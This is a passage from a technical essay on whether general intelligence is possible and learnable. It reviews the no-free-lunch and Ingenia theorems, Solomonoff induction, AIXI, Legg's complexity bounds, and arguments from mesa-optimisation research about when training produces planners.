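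Taken on its own, the finite-budget argument assumes that tasks have nothing in common. A budget of 1,000 covers ten tasks if each needs 100 when learned alone. But if 90 of that 100 goes to things every task needs, such as grammar or basic physics, learning k tasks together takes 90 + 10k, and the same budget covers 91 tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no finite budget covers infinitely many tasks if each needs something of its own. A finite budget can still cover many tasks, though, and how many depends on how much they overlap.

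They discuss overlap under the heading "Why Specialization Wins", where they accept that training one system on several tasks at once helps with some combinations of tasks and does harm, called negative transfer, with others. They rely on a 2017 survey for this and don't estimate which effect is more common. Seto and colleagues' experiments suggest that the answer depends on the training budget.

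Their other evidence is mixed. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a case where focusing on one domain brought dramatic gains. It did, but they don't compare it with a general system with the same resources. They note that planning is intractable in the worst case and that a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting what it plans for. But a general planner could also avoid them whenever its problem has helpful structure. They also accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which scale with computation tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They think a future system will need less built-in knowledge of proteins but will still gain from working only on proteins.

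Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry could match a protein specialist, but they make an exception for a system that recovers specialisation internally. Some large models already send each input to a subset of their parameters, which they treat as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work. Han and colleagues similarly found that different domains relied on largely different neurons in language models. But a single system with specialised parts can still do many tasks and take on new ones. If such systems are allowed, the argument is about how to arrange a general system and no longer shows that one can't exist.

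They want Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of general intelligence. Such a system could adapt to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns a new skill. They test the usual definitions of artificial general intelligence for feasibility, consistency and whether anyone could assess progress. Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, fails on feasibility because the range includes every computable environment. OpenAI's, which asks for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, fails on assessment because the list of tests would never end.

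Many people would call a Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence general, since it could learn any human task, including ones it wasn't built for. Like any other learner, it is subject to the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learner adapts faster than any other on average over all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by counting only tasks with utility, a term they deliberately leave undefined. This is reasonable, and Goldblum and colleagues do much the same when they set aside incompressible data. But once useless tasks can be left out, the theorems no longer count against general systems in particular.

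### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) contains a proof specifically about human-like AI that, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, limits the learner's computing time. In the proof, a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has error-free records of how people behave and may use any learning method, present or future.

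Each situation s in the records is a string of n bits. People might respond to it in any of the ways in a set Bₛ, which is part of the set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that meets this standard over situations drawn from the distribution D of the records:

P[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random choice. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, it equals 5%, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success also shrinks no faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues also guarantee that a suitable program exists.

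They call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable, meaning no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. At n = 100, a fixed power such as n³ is a million, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof works by reduction. It shows that if AI-by-Learning were easy, then Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard, would be easy too. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver is given sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

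Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the samples to the method, as if the inputs were situations and the labels were human behaviour, and collect the program it returns.
2. Test that program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

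If a perfect program exists, repeated runs of the method must eventually return a program that beats chance. If each run has a 10% chance of success, fifty runs all fail only about 0.5% of the time. If no good program exists, the method can't return one. Testing is also quick, since 40,000 fresh samples are enough to tell 51% accuracy from 50%. The whole procedure would be fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast method can't exist.

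Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the claim to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because each also deals with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly make and join the pieces, they could quickly make the whole. They are mainly arguing against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close.

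### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of how people behave. In the reduction, however, D is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be anything a fast program can generate. The proof requires the method to succeed on all of these distributions, but a method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the others.

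With that requirement the theorem is correct, but it is no longer about human-like AI. It shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s, and cryptography depends on it. A good cipher runs quickly, but people without the key can't learn to predict its output from the output they have already seen.

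Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would also imply that no machine could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Language models are a similar counterexample, because they predict what people write far better than chance.

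Van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower bound on the difficulty, since real engineers have worse data and must meet a higher standard than the proof assumes. Guerzhoy replies that the proof makes the problem easier in those respects but harder in another, because it requires success on every distribution. A learner that can't succeed on every distribution, even under the proof's favorable conditions, may still succeed on a particular one.

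Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. First, a repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Second, it might instead rely on some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn, but such a part is hard to identify. For example, people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce output that is very hard to predict. If the records include the written steps, though, the learner can study them, and if they don't, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting messages in a secret code without the key. Third, the proof would have to deal with inductive bias. Networks designed for images learn images easily because their structure suits them, and some learner might suit human behaviour in the same way.

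The disagreement has continued. Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists, repeats the original conclusion and relies on the 2024 proof for it. The proof still lacks a premise about what human behaviour is like.

### Hard in the worst case

Complexity theory usually describes the worst case. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that the field's results mostly concern fully general solutions and how the resources they need grow as problems get larger. These results are little guide to what a system can do with problems of the size and kind it actually meets. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are hard in general. But a computer can solve the puzzle quickly if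 each of its conditions involves only two variables.

There is practical evidence that the difference matters. P = NP is the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most experts think it is false. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have already delivered most of the benefits P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Many useful problems have structure that a learner can exploit, but codes stay hard because people designed them to have no structure that anyone can find.

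Human beings are a problem for anyone who thinks that a physical process can't feasibly produce human-level language. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that such a person must either doubt the standard assumptions of complexity theory or believe that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is incomplete, because intractability describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, while evolution had to succeed only once, at one size, and had a great deal of time. Unlike Dr. Ingenia, evolution also didn't learn from records of human behaviour.

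Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that learning human behaviour is intractable. Guerzhoy does not claim the opposite and has not shown it, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Similarly, no theorem rules out opening the box with 100 switches and no dial, but guessing is hopeless. To estimate how hard general intelligence is to find, one has to know which tasks arise in the world, how much they share, and which solutions a particular search tends to find. Some theoretical results address part of this, such as Shane Legg's bound on how complex a predictor must be, but the no-free-lunch and Ingenia theorems leave it open.

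## How complex a general learner has to be

A general learner could be possible and still be too complicated for any search to find. One reason to think it might be simple is that theorists can define an ideal general learner in a few lines. But no computer can run that learner, and the versions a computer could run are extremely slow.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with every program that fits the data. Each program that prints a sequence of 0s and 1s starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length in bits. The programs that match all the symbols seen so far then predict the next symbol by a weighted vote.

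Suppose there are only three programs. One is 2 bits long and always prints 1, one is 3 bits long and alternates 1 and 0, and one is 5 bits long and repeats 110. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. After a first 1, all three are still possible, and the probability of another 1 is 9/13, or about 69%. If the second digit is also 1, the alternating program is ruled out and the probability of a third 1 rises to 8/9. If the third digit is 0 instead, only the longest program is left, and every later prediction is right.

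The full scheme uses every program, and it learns quickly. *Solomonoff induction* shows that, for any mixture of this kind, the total penalty for bad predictions is at most −log₂ w above that of a hypothesis with starting weight w. So if a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the scheme gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

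No computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general method can identify them all. A deeper obstacle goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run the predictor and, at each step, print whichever symbol it gives the lower probability. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though a program produces it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore can't be computable itself. A computer can approach Solomonoff's probabilities by running the programs for longer and longer, but nobody can tell how close it is, and a longer run may even give a worse estimate.

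### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, extends the same idea from predicting to acting. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs q that could be its environment, and it keeps those that would have produced everything it has observed so far. It then gives each plan of action the score

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total future reward if q is the environment)

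where ℓ(q) is the length of q and the sum covers all the remaining programs. A plan here can say what to do after each possible observation. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, sees what happens, and repeats the calculation.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments count for more. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI also needs no separate rule for when to explore. If an action would help it tell apart two environments that call for different plans, the action's score already includes the expected gain from that information.

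*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that the theory of AIXI has no adjustable parameters and that its major drawback is incomputability. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) accordingly treats AIXI as closer to a formal definition than to an algorithm. Being able to define a general agent's behavior briefly doesn't show that a short program can produce that behavior.

### Universal search

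Leonid Levin's universal search is short and computable. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where multiplying the factors shows whether they are right. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of length ℓ a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time. It checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

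If some program of length ℓ solves the problem in time t, including the time to check the answer, Levin search solves it in time at most about 2^ℓ × t. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so the search is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor. But that constant is enormous. If the best program takes one second, the search may take 34 years when the program is 30 bits long, and 4 × 10²² years when it is 100 bits long. Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only agents up to a given length ℓ and time t, has the same factor of 2^ℓ.

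Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm goes through proofs in order, looking for ones that show a program solves the problem within some time limit, and runs the fastest program certified so far. However, if the shortest proof for a good program is 1,000 bits long, the algorithm may first have to check about 10³⁰¹ proofs. Hutter acknowledges this and presents the result partly as a warning about ignoring constants. He also says that the method doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which would include most of what people use their intelligence for.

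### A sequence that defeats each predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how complex a computable predictor has to be. He gave the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

A predictor that always guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie, gets every symbol of 101010… wrong, even though the sequence is easy to continue. We can construct this sequence by always choosing the symbol the predictor doesn't guess. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 again, and the pattern repeats.

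Legg's proof applies this trick to all predictors:

1. Take any predictor p and build the sequence that contradicts it at every step.
2. A program for that sequence needs only p and a short routine that flips each prediction. If K(p) is the description length of p, the description length of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant that is the same for every predictor.
3. Suppose p learns every sequence with a description length of up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence from step 1, so that sequence must have a description length greater than n.
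4. It follows that n < K(p) + c, and so K(p) > n − c.

Ignoring the constant, a 500-bit predictor can't learn every sequence that 1,000-bit programs can print. It may still learn some sequences far more complex than itself, because the bound applies only to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. For example, if a sequence begins with a billion random digits and continues with only 0s, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be right about every digit once the random ones end.

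### The hardest case costs almost as much as all of them

Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all these sequences. It needs to know one number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever. After seeing k symbols, it does the following:

1. Run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols.
2. Keep those whose first k symbols match what it has seen.
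3. Take the first of these in alphabetical order and predict its next symbol.

Once k is large enough, only the programs that never stop printing get this far, and the symbols seen so far are enough to tell their sequences apart. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so writing h into the predictor takes little more than n bits. The total is at most

n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + a constant

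For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. Such a predictor exists for every n, but no procedure can produce it for every n, because nobody can compute h in general. Computing it would require knowing which programs run forever.

Even a single sequence can require a predictor of about n bits. To build such a sequence, Legg combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one that always copies whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then builds the sequence that contradicts the combined predictor at every step. The predictor being copied is therefore always wrong, so every predictor in the set keeps making mistakes forever and never learns the sequence. Yet the sequence can be described in at most n bits plus a logarithmic term.

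A narrow system that learns only the hardest sequence of complexity n needs at least about n bits, and a general system that learns every sequence of that complexity needs only a logarithmic term more. Generality therefore adds little length to a system that already has to handle the hardest case. Most tasks are easier, though, and a narrow system for an easy task can be much shorter. The general predictor is also far too slow to be practical, since it runs every program of up to n bits.

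### Where the hard sequences come from

The sequences that demand a long predictor take an extraordinary amount of time to compute. Legg proved that one fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps. At the hundredth symbol, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps, so the predictor can learn any long sequence that a real computer could produce.

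The n-bit requirement comes from sequences that nobody will ever encounter. A predictor of constant size is enough for those that somebody might encounter, but it is very slow. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. After 50 symbols, a single prediction takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or some 160,000 years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second.

A cleverer design cannot avoid this in general either. A program that outputs the opposite of each of a predictor's guesses takes barely longer to run than the predictor itself, so Legg's argument applies to running time as well as program length. A predictor that learns every sequence programs can produce within some time limit per symbol must itself need about that much time per symbol or more. No short, fast learner can therefore learn every computable sequence, though one may be able to learn the sequences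 the world actually produces.

Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers a smaller class of predictors, the primitive recursive ones, in which the maximum number of repetitions of every loop is set before the loop begins. These programs always finish, and a computer can list them all. Leshem combines them into one predictor that gives more weight to those that have done well. It adds them gradually, so that the thousandth on the list joins after 499,500 symbols with a starting weight of about one in a million. On any sequence, the combined predictor's long-run average error is no worse than that of any predictor on the list.

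By Putnam's argument, the combined predictor can't itself be primitive recursive. It can also learn things that none of the predictors it combines can. Leshem constructs a sequence on which every primitive recursive predictor does no better in the long run than a coin toss. On the same sequence, the combined predictor's average error falls to zero if its list of predictors is in a suitable order. But this result is again about what is computable, and even a primitive recursive predictor may take an astronomical time to run.

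### Predictors that nobody can certify

Legg's last result applies to any consistent system of axioms that is rich enough to express statements about predictors. Beyond some value of n, the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist.

The argument uses a program that goes through all the proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some predictor p learns every sequence of description length up to n, and then prints p. This program is short because it contains only the axioms, some code for listing proofs, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If it ever found such a proof, the program would be a short description of p. But p must have a description length of about n, which for large n is longer than the program, so the program never finds a proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable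 choices of axioms and programming language, this happens when n is on the order of 1,000.

The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that such axioms leave some true statements about arithmetic unprovable. Legg concludes that researchers can't discover very powerful predictors through mathematics and will have to develop them mainly by experiment.

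That is an obstacle to deriving a general learner from first principles, but much less of an obstacle to finding one by search. Gradient descent and natural selection keep a candidate because it scores well, without requiring a proof that it will continue to. The unprovable statements also cover sequences that take practically forever to compute, and a system could be as general as a person, or far more so, without learning any of those.

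### From length to search difficulty

If a search picked programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular K-bit program would turn up about once in 2ᴷ draws. For K = 100, that is about 10³⁰ draws, the same as for the box with 100 switches and no dial. Such a search would take too long to find even a short general learner.

Drawing the weights of a neural network at random is different, because many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review evidence that simple behaviours take up far more of the space of settings than complex ones do, so that random draws find them much more often. But this is not enough to make random drawing practical for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language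 model with 31 million parameters. They estimated the chance of getting a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one by drawing fresh starting weights:

1 in 10^360,000,000

They compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. It corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. This rough estimate overstates how hard the model was to find, because other networks with different behaviour would have predicted text equally well. Still, ordinary training found Pythia 31M, which no amount of random drawing would have done. Gradient descent gets a slope for every parameter at every step, so 2ᴷ is a poor guide to how long it takes.

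Pakman and colleagues studied a related question, whether drawing weights at random would produce networks as good as those from gradient descent, given enough time. They trained small image classifiers on 30, 300 or 600 pictures. Drawing weights until a network fitted all the pictures would have taken far too long, so they used a method from physics to estimate how well most of the fitting networks do on new pictures. Gradient descent's advantage over random drawing was generally smaller with more training pictures. In these experiments, the design of the network strongly influenced which solution a search would find, and gradient descent made it possible to find one in a reasonable time.

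Short solutions can also be hard for gradient descent to find. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) devised a training score for transformers that rewards short descriptions as well as accuracy. For one algorithmic task, they built a simple solution by hand that worked well on new cases and that the score favoured. But standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find any solution of this kind, even though the score had a slope everywhere, as gradient descent requires. A more direct measure of description length has no usable slope. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such a measure is better suited to evolutionary search, but that evolutionary methods don't yet have hardware and software as well optimised as those for gradient descent.

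Training finds a network that takes a billion bits to describe but fails to find a simple one, so description length is a poor guide to how hard something is for gradient descent to find. AIXI's short definition is therefore no reason to expect training to find anything like it.

Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that training a huge model to predict internet text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff induction that improves with scale. On this view, adding planning to the model would give an approximation of AIXI. They regard the argument as incomplete and leave open how far today's models fit it. *Solomonoff induction* gives a reason for caution: any computable prediction method, good or bad, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's scheme in some programming language.

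### One method or many

Solomonoff induction and Levin search are general because they run every program, including all the narrow ones. A real-world intelligence wouldn't have the resources to do that. It might use one efficient method for everything or combine many narrow methods.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory essay on an online forum, states two hypotheses. According to the compact hypothesis, a single method works efficiently on all or most real-world problems. According to the ensemble hypothesis, no such method exists, and a general system works by selecting, creating and combining narrow methods. "Compact" here means not made up of separate parts, which is different from having a short description. AIXI, for example, has a short description but isn't compact in this sense.

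The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly on evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave an adult able to recognise objects but not faces, and a much rarer condition has the opposite effect. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. People who practise chess or the piano seem to develop dedicated circuits for those skills. The essay also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, but these can't show what works on real problems.

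Other evidence in the essay points to something more flexible. In people born blind, the brain area that normally handles vision does other work, such as reading braille. Children also recover better than adults from damage to the brain's face region. The essay concludes that if people have a general method, it is a procedure for creating narrow ones. It allows that evolution might have started with an ensemble and been unable to switch, in which case we could learn little from the brain about what is possible.

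Specialised parts are weak evidence against a single learning method, because such a method can produce them. A baby who sees thousands of human faces and no monkeys would come to favour human faces whether or not it used a single learning method. The division of labour that Han and colleagues found in language models also came from a single training procedure.

A commenter on the essay made a similar point by distinguishing three kinds of system: one that uses a single process for every task, one that creates special processes as it needs them, and one that has a fixed set of processes and cannot go far beyond it. People seem to be somewhere between the last two. The author replied that they had used "ensemble" to mean a system that creates its own narrow methods, and that a fixed set would be impractical because there are too many kinds of problem.

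They also disagreed about transfer. The essay predicts that under the compact hypothesis, better prediction in one field will improve a system in many others, while under the ensemble hypothesis it may not help in any other field. The commenter objected that improving the machinery that creates narrow methods should help everywhere, and that even a single universal method would need some knowledge that doesn't transfer, such as familiarity with particular chess positions, which is no use in Go. The author answered that better machinery lets a system learn new fields faster but doesn't immediately make it more accurate in all the fields it already knows.

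The same commenter doubted that a regular world must favour a single method. A landscape with a hundred sharp peaks on a flat plain has plenty of structure to exploit, but a climber has to find each peak separately.

These possibilities differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose a fixed ensemble needs ten modules, each 20 bits long, and a search draws programs at random. If the search can test each module on its own task, it needs about a million draws per module, or ten million in all. If it gets credit only when all ten work together, it needs about 10⁶⁰. A single universal method of 40 bits would take about 10¹² draws, far more than finding the ten modules separately, but it would also handle an eleventh task, for which the ensemble would need another module. These sizes are invented, and gradient descent doesn't draw at random. Still, a search can be rewarded for each module it adds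 to an ensemble, whereas half of a universal method may score no better than having none of it.

If general intelligence is instead the ability to create narrow methods, a search has to find the mechanism that creates them, and each new task then requires only some learning. Such a system might do badly on its first attempt at an unfamiliar task but improve quickly. Researchers who measured only the first attempt would mistake it for a narrow system.

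## Whether training on tasks leads to general systems

A general learner may be possible, and may even have a short description, but training on tasks could still return narrow systems every time. The argument that it will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training keeps what scores well on the training tasks.
2. For each fixed task, some narrow solution scores as well as a general one at a lower cost.
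3. Among solutions that score equally well, training favours the one with the lower cost.
4. So training returns a general system only if generality itself raises the score.

The first premise is close to a definition of search, but it doesn't imply that training finds the best solution. Gradient descent only compares a network with its near neighbours and keeps the improvements. The score also covers only the training tasks, so a network trained to find routes in one city would get the same score whether it was excellent or useless in another.

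The argument's weak point is the word "cost", which has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is safest if "cost" means the computation used to run the system, because a general system never needs less computation for a fixed task than the best narrow system does. Premise 3 is true only of resources that training limits or penalises, which often include the number of parameters. If the narrow solution uses less computation but training limits parameters instead, the conclusion doesn't follow.

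### One task or a hundred

Suppose, for illustration, that separate rules take 10,000 parameters per task, while a general method takes 1,000,000 parameters plus 100 for the details specific to each task. For k tasks, the rules need 10,000k parameters and the general method needs 1,000,000 + 100k.

| Number of tasks (k) | Separate rules | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,100 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,001,000 |
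| 101 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,100 |
| 102 | 1,020,000 | 1,010,200 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

The rules for one task are a hundred times smaller than the general method, but for 102 or more tasks, the general method is smaller than all the rules combined. Premise 2 is therefore false for a search that trains one network on all 102 tasks, because the network has to fit them together, even though the premise is still true of each task separately.

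Rules for different tasks can also share parts. If 8,000 of the 10,000 parameters are the same for every task, the network needs only one copy of them, and the rules for k tasks take 8,000 + 2,000k parameters. The general method is then smaller only for 523 or more tasks. Overlap therefore lets one network cover more tasks, but it can also raise the number of tasks needed before a general method is smaller. With no overlap at all, the example breaks down, because 100 extra parameters would not be enough to adapt a common method to each task.

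Even one task can be large enough to favour a general method. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that only has to output the path through one long maze. A list of turns gets longer with the maze, while a program that finds a path through any maze it is given stays the same length. If every junction offers two ways on, each turn takes one bit to record, so a 2,000-bit path-finding program is shorter than the list once the route passes more than 2,000 junctions. A search with a strong enough preference for short programs might therefore return one that solves all mazes after training on a single maze, although the list of turns would run faster.

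Chess resembles the long maze because it has far more positions than anyone could list, but the single strategy of looking ahead using rules of thumb works in all of them. Noughts and crosses is unlike the maze because anyone can play it perfectly by following a few simple rules.

### What training favours

A limit on the number of parameters favours compression, because a network too small to memorise its training data can improve its score by using regularities that cover many examples at once. Hubinger and colleagues list other influences that favour compression, such as penalties on parameter size, designs that reuse parameters in several places, and neural networks' tendency to fit simple functions even without a penalty.

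Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour systems that plan. They expect a penalty on running time to disfavour these systems, because planning takes more computation than running stored heuristics.

But most networks do the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so training doesn't reward a solution for fitting into half the layers. Premise 3 matters mostly when a network has little spare capacity, because capacity freed on one task can then improve the score on another.

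The limits on parameters and time also interact. In a network without loops, each step of a calculation needs its own parameters, so a planner that repeats a 20,000-parameter step 50 times would need 50 copies of it, or a million parameters. A network that can feed its results back into itself needs only one copy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the ability to save and reuse intermediate results to favour planning. Language models have this ability when they write out their reasoning and read it back.

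Gradient descent also has to reach the solution in small steps, nearly all of which improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this "reachability" and suspect it is a serious obstacle to learning planners, since much of a planning algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score.

The parameter example shows how this could happen. With 102 tasks, switching from rules to the general method saves 9,800 parameters, or about 1%. Suppose the general method's million-parameter core does nothing until it is complete. A network that already uses rules must then keep them while the core develops, which takes about 2,020,000 parameters. A network with 1,500,000 parameters can hold either solution, but it can't switch from rules to the general method without temporarily losing performance. Making the network large enough to hold both removes this obstacle but reduces the pressure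 to compress. Real methods may be useful before they are complete, which would make the problem smaller.

*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) points out that gradient descent can fail to reach some solutions. A simple narrow solution can be as unreachable as a general one, so reachability alone doesn't favour either kind.

### When a trained system plans for itself

Hubinger and colleagues mainly studied when training produces a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on some objective. Such a system need not be general, as chess programs show. But unlike a store of fixed responses, a planner can respond to situations that training never covered, so the conditions that favour planning are also relevant to generality.

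Their model of these conditions has N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P units of optimisation, where one unit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Building a planner that does x units of optimisation in each situation uses up f(x) of the supply. Training spreads the rest over all N situations as stored responses, so each situation gets

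(P − f(x))/N + x

The planner's contribution isn't divided by N because all of it goes to the situation at hand. Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of planning takes 50 units of training to build. If all of P goes into the planner, x is 20.

| Number of situations (N) | Optimisation per situation, stored responses only | Optimisation per situation, planner only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
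| 500 | 2 | 20 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of their work, found problems with it. One pointed out that GPT-2 used a single text-prediction policy to do well on many tasks. If the same stored policy serves every situation, stored responses supply 1,000 units however many situations there are, because nothing has to be divided by N. Another objection was that an efficient planner needs knowledge of its domain, so the work of building one should depend on how varied the domain is. The reply accepted this but argued that environments differ more in how much planning they need than in how hard a given amount of planning is to build.

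A commenter in the same discussion raised a more basic doubt about whether hard tasks need planning at all, arguing that a large enough network could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks with heuristics alone. AlphaZero's planning works so well partly because the rules of the game give it a perfect simulator. The programs that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had no such planner, and most of the optimisation behind their play happened during training.

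Another commenter answered with an invented game. A player starts with a random string of text and adds either A or B ten times. After each addition, a cryptographic function scrambles the whole string. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with 1. Rules of thumb should win only about half the time, because the function is designed to leave no usable pattern. A player who can compute the function can try sequences until one wins, which takes two attempts on average. The first commenter replied that the claim covered only "realistic" tasks, a term they could not yet define. The disagreement remains largely unresolved, because it depends on how much of the world, like the scrambled string, has no usable pattern.

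### The case for general-purpose search

John Wentworth expects training to produce systems that can plan in more than one domain. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), he defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. This is only part of general intelligence, which also requires gathering information, modelling the world and carrying out plans.

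Wentworth argues that a search is more likely to find a policy that needs fewer parameters, because more parameter settings produce it. In a network of 100 on-off parameters, a policy that fixes 60 of them occurs in 2⁴⁰ settings, while one that fixes 90 occurs in 2¹⁰, about a billion times fewer. He therefore expects training on many kinds of problem to favour a few general components over many specialised ones.

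Planning also involves solving smaller planning problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A planner that accepts any start and destination can call itself on each leg, so flexibility about goals is useful even to a system that has only one final goal. This directly challenges premise 2, because the narrow task itself calls for a flexible planner.

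General planners are slow without shortcuts, and premise 2 would survive if every shortcut were specific to one task. Wentworth replies that there is a general way to make them:

1. Ignore most of the constraints on a problem.
2. Solve the easier problem that remains.
3. Use its solution to guide work on the full problem.

Someone planning a shopping trip might first look only at their calendar to find a free hour, then think about which shop is nearby and whether the frozen food will melt. If they are always short of time, starting with the calendar will also help them plan a meeting or a holiday, because the shortcut depends on their circumstances and hardly at all on the goal.

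Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for planning, found this persuasive and said it had substantially changed his expectations. He still rejected the argument from compactness. In his view, training finds solutions that generalise because it favours a low *norm*, a measure of the overall size of the parameters, which is different from a short description. A million parameters all equal to 1,000 can be described in one line despite their huge norm, while a million different tiny numbers have a small norm and may have no short description. He added that if large models were compact, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply.

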